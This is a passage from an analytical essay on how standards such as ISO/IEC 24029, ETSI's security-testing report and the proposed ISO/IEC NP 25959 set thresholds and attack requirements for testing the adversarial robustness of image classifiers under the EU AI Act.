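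The draft describes five kinds of assessment and allows three of them to decide whether a network passes.

| Assessment | What the threshold limits | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Fall in performance between normal and abnormal conditions | Pass or fail |
| Targeted test | Percentage of test cases that fail | Pass or fail |
| Statistical reliability | Probability that the network violates a robustness property | Pass or fail |
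| Separability | No threshold | Comparing models |
| Curvature | No threshold | Comparing models |

A limit on the failure percentage is the closest match to robust accuracy, since requiring at least 40 percent robust accuracy is the same as allowing at most 60 percent failures. A poor model can meet a limit on the performance drop, as described earlier. In all three cases the draft compares the measured or estimated value with the threshold without requiring a margin for sampling error.

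The third kind of threshold, which the draft calls a critical probability, suits accidental disturbances better than attacks. An attacker can easily make the linear score described earlier fail, even though the score would meet any realistic critical probability.

The draft also suggests measuring uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which is low when a network is confident, and treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. Low entropy is a poor guide to adversarial robustness, because rescaling a network's scores can make it more confident without removing any adversarial examples.

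The restriction on separability metrics is sensible. The draft's example estimates the smallest harmful perturbation from local slopes and extreme value theory, much as CLEVER does, and gradient masking can inflate such estimates. RDI also seems to be a separability metric, so a good RDI score alone would not be enough for a pass. However, the restriction is only a recommendation, since the draft uses "should" here and "shall" for its requirements.

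### Two sentences on adversarial attacks

The draft has only two sentences on how to measure adversarial robustness. The first is an instruction to compute the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. The second lists possible methods: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and an interpretability technique called trace variation analysis.

The instructions don't specify a norm, a budget, the number of steps or the loss. They also don't mention gradient-free attacks, checks for gradient masking or attacks adapted to a defence, so a single step of the fast gradient sign method would satisfy them.

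These omissions can decide the outcome even when the threshold is fixed in advance. Suppose a provider allows at most 52 percent misclassification at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues would pass a test with seven steps of PGD, which produced a 50.0 percent error rate, and fail one with 20 steps, which produced 54.2 percent. Both tests follow the draft's instructions. A test can be far more misleading than this, as when the ballot classifier kept 100 percent accuracy under a cross-entropy attack with an unlimited budget.

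### Proofs under ISO/IEC 24029-2

Part 2 of the series, a full international standard (ISO, 2023), covers formal methods. The developer describes the network mathematically, states the requirement, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A requirement can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the stable region is.

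The standard distinguishes local from global properties. A local property might be that a classifier still labels one particular car image "car" under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof of this does not cover other images. A global property covers all possible inputs, but it is hard to state for photographs because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. A threshold for image classifiers therefore normally applies to the share of test images for which the local property has been proved.

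Anyone who sets such a threshold also has to decide how to count inconclusive results. In the 2026 verification competition, the verifier certified 66.04 percent of images for the smaller network at 2/255 and left 6.58 percent undecided. The network would pass a 70 percent threshold only if undecided images counted as safe. If a pass is supposed to mean proven robustness, undecided images have to count as failures.

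### Grading the attacker

A standard can also specify how capable an attacker the system must resist. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from another European standards organisation, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. Its full-knowledge group includes PGD, FAB and spatial transformations, and its zero-knowledge group includes Square and the Boundary Attack. These give an evaluator a much better starting list than the ISO draft does. The report also covers criteria for when to stop testing. In the United States, NIST's 2025 report AI 100-2 classifies attacks and defences, which helps evaluators describe a threat model, but it sets no pass mark.

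The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, score the effort an attack requires. This score, called the attack potential, is the sum of points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Laboratories then concentrate on attacks within the effort level they are testing for. *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, a proposal on the website of the British standards body BSI, would adapt the scoring to image recognition, using factors such as GPU time, number of queries and how noticeable the alteration is.

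The proposal suggests a focus for each level of risk, partly because a laboratory can't examine all the research on attacks. It counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness.

| Risk | Example | Attacks to focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal use that is not critical to security | Black-box attacks with little or no knowledge of the product, excluding those that train a model to produce the alterations |
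| Significant | Automated shop checkout | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world, such as a patch on an item |
| High | Object detection for self-driving cars | White-box attacks with full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defences, made to work under real camera and lighting conditions |

The proposal would also match these levels to the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Since certificates under that Act can count towards compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, such a table could eventually affect which tests the law accepts as adequate. It would still not specify how often an attack may succeed.

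Attack potential also changes over time. Suppose a low-level evaluation covers attacks of up to 9 points, and an attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 3 for knowledge. Its total of 13 puts it out of scope. If an AI agent can do the expert's work in an hour, the first two scores might fall to 1 and 2, and the new total of 6 would bring the attack into scope. Agents were breaking some published defences for a few dollars each in 2025, so the scores would need frequent revision.

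At the highest level, the proposal calls for laboratories to look for methods that can break the same or a similar defence. This is a good start, but Tramèr and colleagues found that reusing an old attack without adapting it was a common reason evaluations failed.

### Who should choose the number

The main argument for leaving thresholds to providers is that systems differ too much for a common number. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of medical image classifiers. The first tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. The second trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. The studies used similar networks and the same accuracy measure, but an attack threshold from the first would be little help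 in judging the second system's main risk, a change of population. A common number could also be unreachable, since even people seem to fall short of 95 percent accuracy on images attacked at 8/255.

The objection is that a provider can choose an easy test. Nolte and colleagues note that a favourable metric can make a model look more robust than it is. A provider who declares only l-infinity relevant can report that a network passes comfortably even if it mostly fails under l1. Tamponi and colleagues warn that generic standards leave room for arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. The Commission's formal request for standards calls for verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. Without that guidance, a provider could pick the easiest option.

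The objection is stronger against letting providers choose the method than against letting them choose the threshold. Anyone who reads the documentation can see that a 40 percent threshold is low and ask why. A weak attack is much harder to notice, because 50 percent accuracy looks the same in a report whether the search was short or thorough. Standards could therefore leave the threshold to the provider, or to rules for each field, and still set minimum requirements for the attacks: tests of every plausible perturbation type, a gradient-free search, checks for masking and at least one attack adapted to the defence.

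A fixed list of attacks would soon be outdated, and developers could tune defences to it. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a repository of recommended methods that standards bodies maintain and providers can add to. A new attack could enter the repository long before a committee finished revising a standard. But providers have an interest in easy tests, so independent evaluators should help decide which attacks become the minimum.
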